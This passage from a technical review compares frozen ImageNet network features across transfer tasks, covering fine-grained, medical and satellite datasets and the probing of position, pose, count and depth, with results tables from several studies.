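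They first removed the 1,000 training classes and every class that contains one of them, such as "cat", which contains "tiger cat". They also dropped all classes of people, classes with fewer than 782 images, 70 offensive or vague classes, and any class that contained another remaining one. This left 5,146 classes, which they ranked by how close each is to ImageNet-1k in WordNet. Their measure of closeness, called Lin similarity, is

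$$\operatorname{sim}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2\log p(c_{12})}{\log p(c_1)+\log p(c_2)}$$

where $c_{12}$ is the most specific category that contains both classes and $p(c)$ is the share of all categories that fall under $c$. Suppose there are 10,000 categories, and take two that have no subcategories. If the most specific category containing both covers 10 categories, their similarity is 0.75. If it covers 100, the similarity is 0.5, and if they share only the root of the hierarchy, it is 0. A new class gets the similarity of its closest ImageNet-1k class. Sariyildiz and colleagues then cut the ranked list into five levels of 1,000 classes, from the nearest (Level 1) to the most distant (Level 5).

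Each level has about 1.1 million training images, nearly as many as ImageNet-1k, so accuracies are comparable across levels. The researchers froze 31 downloaded networks and fitted a separate linear classifier for each level. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet-1k | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 |
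| ResNet-50, ReLabel | supervised, several labels per picture | 78.6 | 64.9 | 58.8 | 54.8 |
| DeiT-S | supervised | 79.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 59.1 |
| DeiT-B, distilled | supervised | 84.2 | 73.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR-v2 | self-supervised | 70.5 | 68.2 | 63.7 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | self-supervised | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | image-text | 73.4 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 63.5 |

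Every network does worse as the categories get further from the training classes, and the decline continues through Levels 4 and 5. By Level 3, the supervised ResNet-50 has lost 16.8 points. DINO, which learned from the same photographs without their labels, has lost only 11.6, moving from one point behind the supervised network to four points ahead. CLIP's small losses are harder to interpret because its web data may well have included the supposedly new categories.

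The distant classes may be harder to tell apart, but that cannot explain the whole decline. When Sariyildiz and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised ResNet-50 on each level, the frozen features fell further behind the fine-tuned network as distance grew.

Among supervised networks, a lead on ImageNet can disappear or reverse on other categories. DeiT-S, a vision transformer, leads ResNet-50 by 3.8 points on the training classes but by only 0.1 at Level 3, and is slightly behind at Level 5. The ReLabel version of ResNet-50 scores 2.8 points higher than the standard version on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower at Level 3. A large enough lead does persist, as with the distilled DeiT-B, which has 86 million weights, uses larger input images and was the best network overall.

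DINO's advantage also depends on having enough labelled pictures. With one training picture per class, its Level 3 accuracy was 14.7%, against 16.7% for the supervised ResNet-50. The two were almost equal at 8 pictures per class, and DINO moved ahead at 16. On Level 1, whose classes are closer to the training classes, DINO needed 64 pictures per class to move ahead.

### Fine distinctions within a familiar class

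Frozen features do badly at recognising car models, even though a particular model of car is very close to ImageNet's "sports car" in WordNet. The following accuracies are for ResNet-50 in experiments by Kornblith and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Frozen features | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 2,040 | 93.2 | 87.9 |
| Pets | 37 | 3,680 | 91.5 | 78.1 |
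| Food | 101 | 75,750 | 74.1 | 84.3 |
| Cars | 196 | 8,144 | 59.5 | 88.5 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 6,667 | 58.5 | 79.6 |
| Birds | 500 | 47,386 | 52.2 | 68.2 |

The most telling result is on cars, where a network trained only on 8,144 car photographs beats the frozen features by 29 points. The pictures therefore contain the necessary detail, and the architecture can extract it. Fine-tuning also closes the gap, reaching 91.7%. ImageNet did not lack cars either, since its training set has 12,455 car pictures, more than the car dataset itself.

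ImageNet's labels may explain the scores on cars and pets, but not the score on flowers. ImageNet has only ten car classes, so training on it does not require a network to separate two similar saloons. The score on pets is high, and most of the breeds are ImageNet classes. But ImageNet has very few plant classes, and the frozen features still reach 93.2% on 102 kinds of flower, perhaps because many of them differ in colour and overall shape.

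Recent results from networks trained without labels are a more serious problem for this explanation. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, fitted linear probes to 15 frozen self-supervised networks pretrained only on ImageNet-1k images. None scored above 63.6% on aircraft or 73.9% on cars, but all scored between 82.9% and 93.6% on pets. If coarse labels were the only cause, these networks should not share the weakness. The photographs themselves, or the random crops and colour changes that many self-supervised methods use, may partly cause it. Some of the weakness could also come from the probes, most of which were trained for only ten passes through the small datasets.

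Three of their networks show how little the ImageNet score helps with such categories (accuracy in per cent, frozen features):

| Network | ImageNet-1k | Cars | Aircraft | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, ViT-H/14 | 79.3 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 86.8 | 92.8 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 78.2 | 73.9 | 63.6 | 94.6 | 93.6 |
| MAE, ViT-L/16 | 75.1 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 85.4 | 91.3 |

I-JEPA is the largest of the three models and the best on ImageNet, but it trails DINO by nearly 15 points on cars. All three are within 2.3 points of each other on pets.

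### Pretraining on the right kind of picture

Another remedy for missing distinctions is to pretrain on images where those distinctions matter. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) tested this with SimDINOv2, a simplified version of the self-supervised method behind DINOv2. They trained it on about 1.1 million photographs of 4,271 plant species from iNaturalist, a website where people upload pictures of wildlife. They compared the resulting network with public SimDINOv2 networks trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about as many images.

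The evaluation kept the features frozen and used one or five labelled pictures per class. It averaged the features of each class and assigned each new picture to the class with the nearest average. Two of the four test collections cover plant diseases, and the other two cover species. The plant-trained networks had clearly better features than the ImageNet ones for both sizes of vision transformer tested. They were also competitive with, and sometimes beat, two specialised networks trained on species labels or captions. The comparison did not include a supervised ImageNet network, so it shows the value of plant pictures only within self-supervised training.

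The plant networks were also trained differently, which may account for part of their lead. In this type of self-supervised training, the network learns to ignore whatever differs between versions of the same photograph, such as colour if one version is in greyscale, or fine texture if one is blurred. Ignoring these features does little harm when telling a dog from a bus, but botanists rely on colour and leaf veins to identify plants.

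Moummad and colleagues measured the effect with small ResNet-18 networks, trained from scratch on 213,550 plant pictures. They classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours in feature space:

| Training | Alterations besides cropping and flipping | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 3.70 |
| Without labels | colour jitter, greyscale, blur, solarising | 9.70 |
| Without labels | colour jitter, greyscale, blur | 9.96 |
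| Without labels | colour jitter, fewer colour levels, rotation and shearing | 10.35 |
| With species labels | none | 10.61 |

Adding greyscale to the best label-free recipe reduced its accuracy to 9.83%, and adding blur reduced it to 8.76%. All these scores are low because there are 4,271 species to choose from. With a suitable set of image alterations, training without labels almost matched training with them.

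### Medical, satellite and field images

Kornblith and colleagues used only datasets that came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) used six datasets collected for practical purposes. They tested 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4% and tuned the training settings extensively for each. They fine-tuned the networks in every experiment, so none of the results are for frozen features.

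All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns describe the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained for each additional point of ImageNet accuracy.

| Task (measure) | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B4 | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet-1k (accuracy)* | *73.4* | *76.1* | *83.4* | | |
| Animals in camera traps (accuracy) | 75.9 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
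| Severity of diabetic eye disease (weighted kappa) | 92.9 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images (macro F1) | 67.9 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma (area under the ROC curve) | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves (accuracy) | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images (accuracy) | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

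EfficientNet-B4 beat VGG-16, a 2014 design, by ten points on ImageNet but did worse on four of the six tasks. Higher ImageNet accuracy helped among the least accurate models. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, scored only 63.6 on the camera traps and 38.5 on the proteins. Above about 70% ImageNet accuracy, further gains made a noticeable difference only on the proteins and, to a smaller extent, the camera traps.

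A task with no room for improvement would produce the same flat line, which probably explains the satellite image results. Scores on the eye disease task could still improve considerably, but better ImageNet networks did not raise them. Fang and colleagues submitted their networks to the online competition that the dataset came from, where stronger image alterations alone raised the score of a ResNet-50 by about 0.03 on the kappa scale. With these alterations, larger images and more data, their Inception-ResNet v2 scored 0.896, while the winning team scored 0.927 with the same architecture.

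The number of classes does not explain the difference from the earlier study either, because Fang and colleagues used the same procedure on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and found the usual strong correlation. They suspect that the source of the pictures matters most, since a network trained on web photographs has seen pictures like those in other web datasets. By a standard measure of the difference between image sets, all six practical datasets are further from ImageNet than 11 of the 12 web datasets. But distance alone does not predict where ImageNet accuracy helps. The slope is steepest for the protein images, which are the furthest from ImageNet, and almost flat for the cassava pictures, which are ordinary photographs of leaves.

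Different pretraining data can help, but not consistently. With the same ViT-B/16 architecture, pretraining on CLIP's web data gave 77.8 on the camera traps, compared with 72.1 for ImageNet, but 92.1 on eye disease, compared with 92.6 for ImageNet. The largest CLIP network, which also takes larger images, beat every ImageNet network on all six tasks.

Fine-tuning can build features that a network lacked, so these results may not hold for frozen features. Recent evidence on frozen features is consistent with them, though. Das and Chaudhari's new self-supervised method beats the next-best method by 1.8 points on ImageNet, but on six datasets from other fields, including galaxies, chest X-rays and abdominal CT scans, its features do about as well as those of most other self-supervised methods.

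### Choosing a network by its ImageNet score

An ImageNet score is most useful for choosing a network when the new categories are everyday things in web photographs and the candidates share a training recipe. In that case, the results of Kornblith and colleagues give a simple rule that the odds of a correct answer rise by about the same factor on the new task as on ImageNet. Between MobileNet v2 and Inception-ResNet v2, for example, that factor is about 1.6 both on ImageNet and on average over their 12 datasets. By this rule, replacing a network that scores 76% on ImageNet with one that scores 78% should raise a frozen-feature accuracy of 60% to about 63%, and one of 90% to about 91%. Results on individual datasets can differ from these estimates by several points.

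If two networks were trained with different recipes, a lead of up to about four points on ImageNet is no reason to prefer one over the other. Leads of this size disappeared or reversed in the ReLabel, DeiT-S and I-JEPA results. The same caution applies to fine distinctions such as car models, even with images from the web.

For medical, satellite or field images, ImageNet scores are almost no help in choosing between networks that score above 70%. Results on other practical datasets are a better guide. The networks' ranking on the camera-trap task had a correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on the other five tasks and 0.58 with their ranking on ImageNet. For cassava leaves, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.52. It is better still to probe a few candidate networks on the new images, using as many labelled examples per category as the real task will have, because the best network may change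 between five examples and five hundred.

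## Reading position, pose, count and depth

In most experiments, a linear probe on frozen ImageNet features can recover the position, pose, number and distance of objects, at least roughly. Many researchers had expected a network trained on ImageNet labels to discard these properties, because they have no bearing on the label. Accuracy varies widely between properties, and supervised ImageNet networks trail the best current encoders on hand pose and gaze.

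### Position becomes easier to read in later layers

Primates recognise objects with a series of brain areas called the ventral stream. Cells in each area respond to a larger part of the visual field than cells in the area before, and tolerate more variation in an object's position. By this reasoning, the last area, the inferior temporal cortex (IT), should carry plenty of information about what an object is and little about where it is. Convolutional networks have a similar layout, so their later layers were expected to do the same.

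The lecture slides *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream* (Yamins, 2025) describe an experiment, published in 2016, in which Yamins and three colleagues tested this prediction. They made 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces. They gave each object a random position, size and angle and pasted it onto an unrelated photograph, so that the background gave no clue to the category. They then trained a network on ImageNet classification and fitted linear classifiers and regressions to its layers at many points during training.

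As the network got better at naming objects, their horizontal position, size and rotation could also be read more accurately from its top hidden layer. Scores for these properties also rose from layer to layer, and all were highest in the top hidden layer. Measuring the same network throughout training serves a similar purpose to comparing it with an untrained baseline. The architecture stayed fixed while the scores rose, so the improvement came from learning to classify.

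Recordings from macaque monkeys showed the same pattern. Every measured property could be read more accurately from IT than from V4, an earlier area, or from a simulation of V1, the first area of the visual cortex. Position was moderately harder to read from IT than category. A decoder would need an estimated 770 recording sites to match people at naming the category, 1,400 for horizontal position, and only 250 for an object's width or height.

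The order reversed for simpler pictures of striped patches on a grey background, where position and orientation could be read better from the simulated V1 than from V4 or IT. Yamins concludes that position is not really a low-level property once objects and backgrounds are complex. On plain grey, the object is wherever the pixels are not grey, but in a cluttered photograph it first has to be separated from the scene, which probably takes much the same computation as recognising it. This account fits the results of Kutluozen and colleagues, who used drawn scenes and found that position could be read better from raw pixels than from any network. A test of position on simple drawings is therefore weak evidence about photographs.

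Information about position remains in the penultimate layer of a network like ResNet-50, even though that layer averages each filter's responses over the whole grid. The average would stay the same if moving an object only moved its responses to other cells, but in real networks the move can also change the strength of those responses. Each cell in the final grid depends on a large part of the picture, often including its edges, so a filter can respond more strongly to an object that has the edge of the picture close on its left. The average keeps some of that difference.

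Averaging should remove less information about count. If a filter responded once to each object, its average would be proportional to the number of objects. But a large object covers more cells than a small one, so the average would also increase with object size, and a probe would need other features to distinguish two large objects from four small ones.

### Eight structured tasks on frozen features

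The widest comparison of such properties on an ImageNet ResNet-50 is still *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver et al., 2019), which introduced a set of 19 tasks known as VTAB. Seven "natural" tasks use ordinary photographs of subjects such as pets, flowers and scenes. Four "specialised" tasks use medical, satellite or aerial images. Eight "structured" tasks involve predicting the number, location, orientation or distance of objects, mostly in computer-generated pictures.

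The benchmark treats every task as classification. For a quantity such as distance, it divides the range into intervals, and the probe has to choose one. An answer that is off by one interval counts as wrong, so a probe with 40% accuracy may still make mostly close predictions. Each task has a version with 1,000 labelled examples and a full version. Zhai and colleagues pretrained all their networks on ImageNet-1k images and used ResNet-50 or a similar design, so the networks differ mainly in training objective.

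Their main results are for fine-tuned networks, but they also fitted linear probes to the frozen features. With 1,000 examples, the supervised ResNet-50 averaged 66% on the natural tasks, 78% on the specialised ones and 39% on the structured ones. These averages are not directly comparable, because the tasks have different numbers of classes.

For each structured task, the next table compares the supervised network with two others that learned without labels. The "rotation" network learned to recognise how far a picture had been turned from upright. The autoencoder learned to compress pictures and rebuild them. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, first with 1,000 labels and then with the full dataset.

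| Task (frozen features) | Supervised | Rotation | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects in a generated scene | 40.7 / 61.7 | 41.2 / 56.6 | 27.0 / 30.7 |
| Distance in the same scenes | 38.2 / 55.1 | 50.9 / 64.8 | 51.4 / 57.3 |
| Location of a flat shape | 42.7 / 75.4 | 60.0 / 75.1 | 61.0 / 79.7 |
| Orientation of a flat shape | 37.1 / 62.2 | 30.2 / 36.1 | 11.1 / 13.6 |
| Horizontal viewing angle of an object | 20.4 / 72.0 | 21.7 / 38.3 | 17.8 / 20.1 |
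| Elevation of the camera | 25.6 / 44.1 | 37.2 / 52.8 | 21.5 / 25.9 |
| Distance to the nearest vehicle, street photographs | 67.7 / 74.4 | 60.3 / 62.0 | 39.1 / 41.0 |
| Time to reach an object in a generated maze | 36.7 / 50.6 | 33.1 / 46.0 | 25.6 / 30.3 |

The label "structured" covers tasks with quite different results. The supervised features are clearly ahead on orientation and on the distance to a vehicle, but behind on camera elevation and on distance in generated scenes. The autoencoder's features classify only 7.7% of the pet pictures correctly, against 87.7% for the supervised network, yet they give the location of a shape more accurately. The pictures in the location task show one white shape on black, and an autoencoder has to rebuild the shape in the right place. Features that stay close to the pixels are enough for this task, as they are for the stripes on grey.

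The number of labels matters as much as the features. On the horizontal viewing angle, the supervised probe went from 20.4% with 1,000 labels to 72.0% with the full dataset, so its low accuracy with few labels doesn't show that the features lacked the angle. Overfitting probably contributed to the low score, because Zhai and colleagues fitted the probe with their fine-tuning settings, which include no L2 penalty. The figures for 1,000 labels are best read as lower limits on what the features capture.

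Camera elevation is a more convincing example of the frozen features failing. Even with the full dataset, the supervised probe reached only 44.1%, while the same network reached 97.7% after fine-tuning. The images contain the information and the architecture can extract it, but the frozen features do not hold it in a form a linear probe can use. Zhai and colleagues did not probe an untrained network, so their frozen results cannot show how much of any score came from ImageNet training.

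### What the fine-tuned results support

VTAB is better known for a stronger conclusion, based on fine-tuned networks, that supervised ImageNet representations are "extremely limited" for structured tasks. The most striking example is camera elevation with 1,000 labels, where the pretrained network reached 57.8% and a network trained from scratch reached 79.1%, so ImageNet pretraining seems to have done harm.

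The result in this example depends on the amount of data and the search over settings. With the full dataset, the pretrained network scored higher, at 98.5% against 94.0%. With 1,000 labels, the large gap appeared only after a search over 100 random combinations of settings for each task. With the lighter search that Zhai and colleagues used for their main results, the two networks were nearly equal, at 35.8% and 36.9%.

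Elevation was also the exception among the structured tasks. After the same heavy search, with 1,000 labels, pretraining helped on six of the eight, including counting (78.8% against 66.0%) and distance to the nearest vehicle (73.9% against 63.8%). It lowered accuracy by less than a point on distance in generated scenes. These results show how good a starting point the weights are for further training, not what the frozen features hold.

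The same caution applies to the finding that self-supervised networks do slightly better than supervised ones on structured tasks. Zhai and colleagues based it on fine-tuning with 1,000 labels. With frozen features, which does better depends on the number of labels. The self-supervised rotation network averages 42% with 1,000 labels, above the supervised network's 39%, but 54% with the full datasets, below the supervised network's 62%.

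These scores have changed less in seven years than one might expect. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to more recent self-supervised encoders on the 1,000-label version of VTAB in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. The first row below is the supervised ResNet-50 from 2019, which was probed somewhat differently, so differences of a few points between it and the other rows mean little.

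| Frozen network | Pretraining pictures | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | ImageNet-1k | 66.2 | 77.8 | 38.6 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | much larger collection | 75.5 | 84.4 | 42.5 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-L | ImageNet-1k | 54.0 | 78.4 | 38.0 |
| MAE, ViT-L | ImageNet-1k | 60.1 | 80.2 | 45.4 |
| data2vec 2.0, ViT-L | ImageNet-1k | 51.9 | 77.8 | 46.5 |

DINOv2 leads the old supervised network by nine points on natural tasks and by four on structured ones. The networks with the best structured scores are mediocre on natural photographs. MAE learns by filling in the hidden parts of a picture, which requires it to encode where things are. Every network in the table gets fewer than half of the structured answers right. Lowe and colleagues report only group averages, so the four-point gain on structured tasks could come from any of the eight.

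### The angles of finger joints

Object classification doesn't require telling a fist from an open palm, so finger positions are a demanding test of the features. Shkolnikov used 8,000 pictures from FreiHAND, a dataset of hands from 32 people, fitting a probe on 6,400 and testing it on the other 1,600. The probe predicted five angles, one per finger, each averaged over the finger's three joints. It was a ridge regression constrained so that the five predictions shared a small number of directions in the features.

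Shkolnikov later tested some of the same networks on gaze, using 45,000 pictures of 15 people's faces. The scores are R² except for the hand error, which is an average in degrees.

| Network | Pretraining | Hand R² | Hand error | Gaze, sideways | Gaze, up and down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-L | supervised, ImageNet-1k | 0.379 | 7.65° | not tested | not tested |
| ConvNeXt-L | supervised, ImageNet-1k | 0.405 | 7.49° | not tested | not tested |
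| ConvNeXt-L | supervised, ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 0.455 | 7.05° | 0.709 | 0.249 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | self-supervised | 0.523 | 6.39° | 0.803 | 0.360 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | image-text | 0.551 | 6.19° | 0.854 | 0.259 |
| DINOv3, ViT-L | self-supervised | 0.556 | 6.11° | 0.855 | 0.719 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-L | image-text and self-supervised | 0.559 | 6.14° | 0.844 | 0.248 |

Two more encoders, SigLIP and InternViT, scored 0.550 and 0.547 on hands. Shkolnikov treats them as interchangeable with CLIP, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. A statistical test supported this for all ten pairs among the five, using a difference of 0.03 as the limit for equivalence.

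The gap between supervised networks and this group looks smaller in degrees than in R². The spread of the angles suggests that always guessing each finger's mean would give an average error of about 10 degrees. The two networks trained on ImageNet-1k reduce that to about 7.5 degrees, and the best encoders reduce it to just over 6. Supervised features therefore achieve nearly two thirds of the best encoders' improvement over guessing the mean. Some joints are hard for every network. With DINOv3's features, for example, R² was 0.54 for the knuckles and 0.56 for the middle joints, but only 0.27 for the joints nearest the fingertips.

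A high probe score does not mean that a model uses the angle. Shkolnikov asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures in words, to estimate the same angles. Its answers were off by 39.3 degrees on average, and by 20.0 degrees when the prompt included three solved examples. Both are worse than guessing the mean. A linear probe on one of the model's own layers was off by 7.28 degrees. The probe was trained on 6,400 labelled pictures, so the comparison is uneven, but when Shkolnikov fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 2,000 pictures, the error in the written answers fell to 7.45 degrees.

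### Is the training objective the cause?

Shkolnikov concludes that the training objective determines how well pose can be read, and that architecture matters much less. The evidence on architecture is reasonable, since DeiT3-L, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, were both trained on ImageNet-1k labels and their scores differ by only 0.026.

The evidence on the objective is much weaker, because no two networks in the comparison differ only in their objective. The five leading encoders also saw far more pictures. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, while ImageNet-1k has 1.3 million. When Shkolnikov kept the architecture and the supervised objective and changed only the dataset, from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k, R² rose from 0.405 to 0.455. That step alone closes a third of the gap to the leading group. (It brings many more classes as well as more pictures,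 so it is not a pure test of quantity either.)

The agreement among the five encoders also casts doubt on the conclusion. One is purely self-supervised, others learned from captions, and some combine several methods, yet they all score within 0.012 of each other. If the training objective were decisive, such different objectives should produce different scores. All five were pretrained on very large datasets and without relying on a fixed list of classes, so these results cannot separate the effects of the two.

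Model size is another possible explanation. Shkolnikov describes the smaller ViT-B networks as nearly matching the larger ViT-L ones, but the larger size raises SigLIP from 0.479 to 0.550 and DINOv2 from 0.482 to 0.523. SigLIP's gain is bigger than the gain from ImageNet-22k, and it shows that a gap of 0.07 can arise with the objective unchanged. Size cannot explain why DeiT3-L does badly, since DeiT3-L has about as many weights as the leading encoders.

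Shkolnikov also compared the features directly using CKA, a similarity index that is 1 for features that match apart from a rotation and a change of scale. CLIP and SigLIP 2 have a CKA of only 0.41 but almost the same R², while DINOv2 and DINOv3 have a CKA of 0.88 and differ in R² by 0.033. Over all 28 pairs of eight networks, similarity was unrelated to the difference in accuracy. One possible reason is that five angles take up at most five directions in a space of about a thousand, so two networks can encode them equally well even if their features have little else in common.

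Shkolnikov describes a split that puts different people in the training and test sets only for the head-pose task. The procedure for the hand pictures allows the same person to appear in both sets, and the gaze pictures were split at random. The hand and gaze probes may therefore have benefited from recognising people, and nested cross-validation does not remove this advantage unless the folds also separate people. Their scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new people, and the ranking of encoders could change if some are better at telling people apart.

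Shkolnikov reports a deeply negative R² for the control with raw pixels and infers that the networks add a great deal, but the control is weak evidence for this. A ridge regression on any features should score about 0 if the penalty is large enough, so the negative score suggests that the largest penalty tried, 1,000, was too small for a probe on 150,528 pixel values. Shkolnikov did not test an untrained network.

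Isolating the effect of the objective would require training one architecture on the ImageNet-1k images, once with labels and once without, and probing both versions on hands of people who were not in the training set. Until someone does this, we can safely conclude only that finger angles can be read less accurately from networks trained only on ImageNet labels than from large modern encoders. The objective, the data or both may contribute to the difference.

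### Gaze, heads and rigid objects

The training objective does not fully explain the gaze results either. Features from all the networks predict sideways gaze fairly well. For gaze up and down, the supervised ConvNeXt-L (0.249) scores about the same as CLIP and SigLIP 2, DINOv2 scores somewhat higher, and DINOv3 scores much higher (0.719). DINOv2 and DINOv3 have closely related objectives, so something else about DINOv3 must explain most of its lead. The average error is 5.11 degrees for ConvNeXt-L, 4.53 for DINOv2 and 3.14 for DINOv3.

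Head pose is the cleanest of these tests, because the four people in the test set do not appear in training, but it includes no supervised network. Shkolnikov obtained an average R² of 0.607 with DINOv3, 0.532 with DINOv2 and 0.455 with SigLIP 2, which had scored highest on the hands test. Nodding was easy to read from all three models, with an R² of at least 0.87. Sideways tilt was almost unreadable from averaged features, but a probe that gives different parts of the image different weights recovers it.

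The differences between networks disappeared on solid objects. Shkolnikov probed for the rotation of 21 household objects in 900 video frames, and every network tested scored about 0.70. Solid objects may be easier than hands because they have only three angles of rotation, while a hand has many joints that move separately. With only 21 objects, the probe may also have learned how each one usually lies.

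### Counting

The best evidence on counting comes from the generated scenes in VTAB. A linear probe on the frozen features of a supervised ResNet-50 counted the objects correctly in 40.7% of the pictures when trained with 1,000 labels, and in 61.7% when trained on the full dataset. When Zhai and colleagues trained the whole network on the full dataset, accuracy was 99.8% starting from ImageNet pretraining and 99.7% starting from random weights. Linear probes on frozen features therefore miss a good deal of the information about number that is in the pictures.

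Some of the information about count may be in the features in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Zhai and colleagues trained two more networks on ImageNet labels combined with a self-supervised objective. After fine-tuning with 1,000 labels and an extensive hyperparameter search, these networks counted correctly in 96.2% and 96.4% of the scenes, compared with 78.8% for the network trained on ImageNet labels alone. Linear probes on their frozen features showed no such advantage, scoring 40.2% and 39.2%, compared with 40.7% for the labels-only network.

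None of the self-supervised networks in that study solved the problem. With the full dataset, the best of them was BigBiGAN, which learns by generating and encoding pictures. It reached 62.7%, one percentage point more than the supervised network.

Recent probes use real photographs but report the results in less detail. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for models that learn from video recorded by cameras on infants' heads. One part tests image encoders on counting objects and estimating depth, and combines the two into a single score for visual properties. A medium-sized DINOv2 network pretrained on a very large image collection scored 43.5. Networks of the same design trained on orders of magnitude fewer images, paired with captions, scored between 44 and 45. The first network did much better on object recognition, scoring 76.3 against about 66 for the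 others.

More data improved recognition by ten points but left the combined score for counting and depth unchanged. A combined score can stay level while one part rises and the other falls, so this result is easy to overinterpret. The benchmark also includes no supervised ImageNet network. Its results do match VTAB's in showing that better object recognition brings little automatic improvement in counting.

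Tests of counting on photographs should check for shortcuts, because a probe can predict the number from the objects' category or from the total area they cover. Pictures showing the same kind of object in different numbers and sizes would separate counting from both shortcuts.

### Depth and distance

VTAB's results vary most on tasks that involve judging distance, seemingly because of the type of picture. In generated scenes of simple solids, the supervised features scored 38.2% with 1,000 labels, more than ten points below the rotation network and the autoencoder. But the supervised features did better than both at judging the distance to the nearest vehicle in street photographs taken from a car.

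The street task is the only structured one in which the frozen supervised features beat a network that Zhai and colleagues trained from scratch with an extensive search for settings. The frozen features scored 67.7% to the network's 63.8% with 1,000 labels, and 74.4% to 68.4% with the full dataset. ImageNet includes many kinds of vehicle, and a close car fills more of the picture than a distant one. Features that respond more strongly to cars that look larger would give a usable estimate of distance without representing the layout of the scene. That estimate would fail on a toy car or an unfamiliar object.

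Having seen the objects before may also help the probe judge distance in the household-object videos. Shkolnikov predicted distance from the camera with an R² of 0.87 to 0.91 for all five networks in the detailed results, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 for sideways position. None of these was a supervised ImageNet network. The probe had been trained on the same 21 objects, and when an object's real size is known, its apparent size indicates its distance.

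Each of these probes predicts one number for a whole picture. Shkolnikov contrasts them with work by El Banani and colleagues, which evaluates depth together with surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces) and matching points between two views. These tasks depend on the features at each place in the picture, so a good score for predicting a car's distance doesn't show that the features would give a good depth map. Penultimate-layer features of a ResNet-50 are poorly suited to such maps because they are averages over the whole picture.

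Gunay (2025) notes in *Decoding Object Depth from the Macaque IT Cortex* that neuroscientists, too, had left depth relatively unexplored in IT, although they had already found identity, size, position and pose there. The experiment uses 465 photographs of single objects and compares IT recordings with artificial networks, which would extend the 2016 comparison to real scenes.

### Each property and the evidence for it

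The ratings below apply to frozen features from networks trained on ImageNet labels. Percentages are accuracies with 1,000 labels and with the full dataset, and the other figures are R².

| Property | How well a linear probe reads it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture | Fairly well. 43% and 75% for flat shapes, and better in later layers on cluttered scenes | Strong that it is readable. Moderate that training improves it, since the effect depends on the pictures (Zhai and colleagues; Yamins) |
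| Size | Readable, and better in later layers | Moderate. One careful experiment with artificial composites (Yamins) |
| Orientation of an object | Partly. 37% and 62% for flat shapes, 20% and 72% for the horizontal viewing angle | Moderate. Several tasks, but no untrained baseline in VTAB (Zhai and colleagues) |
| Elevation of the camera | Poorly. 26% and 44% | Moderate. One dataset, but fine-tuning shows that the pictures contain the information (Zhai and colleagues) |
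| Finger joints | Partly. 0.38 to 0.41, or 0.46 with ImageNet-22k, against 0.56 for DINOv3 | Moderate for the ranking, weak for its cause. The same people may appear in training and test sets (Shkolnikov) |
| Gaze | Sideways fairly well (0.71), up and down poorly (0.25), against 0.86 and 0.72 for DINOv3 | Weak. One supervised network and a random split (Shkolnikov) |
| Number of objects | Partly. 41% and 62% | Moderate for generated scenes, weak for photographs (Zhai and colleagues) |
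| Distance | Fairly well for vehicles on streets (68% and 74%), poorly in generated scenes (38% and 55%) | Moderate. The probe may rely on the apparent size of familiar objects (Zhai and colleagues) |

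## Reading colour, texture, style and human judgements

An ImageNet classifier's frozen features reveal whether a photograph has been blurred or turned grey, even though neither change affects the photograph's label. They also contain more information about an object's shape than the classifier's predictions suggest. They are less good at predicting how people compare and describe objects, and networks trained on larger and more varied collections are clearly better at this.

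### Detecting alterations to a picture

In *Substance or Style* (2023), Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues altered every photograph in ImageNet-1k in 30 ways. Some alterations blurred the picture, added noise or shifted its hues. Others covered it with a wall of grinning faces or repainted it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They ran all the versions through six frozen networks and trained a small probe to name the alteration from the features alone. Guessing would be right 3.2% of the time, because "unaltered" was a 31st possible answer.

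A second test sorted alterations into nine groups, again with "unaltered" as an extra answer, and kept 15 alterations out of the probe's training. For example, the probe learned the "style transfer" group from six styles and then had to recognise seven new ones.

One of the six networks was supervised. Among the self-supervised networks, SimCLR learns by matching altered versions of the same photograph, MAE learns by filling in hidden parts, and CAN combines both methods. ALIGN is an image-text network like CLIP. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and its last three columns cover only alterations that the probe was not trained on.

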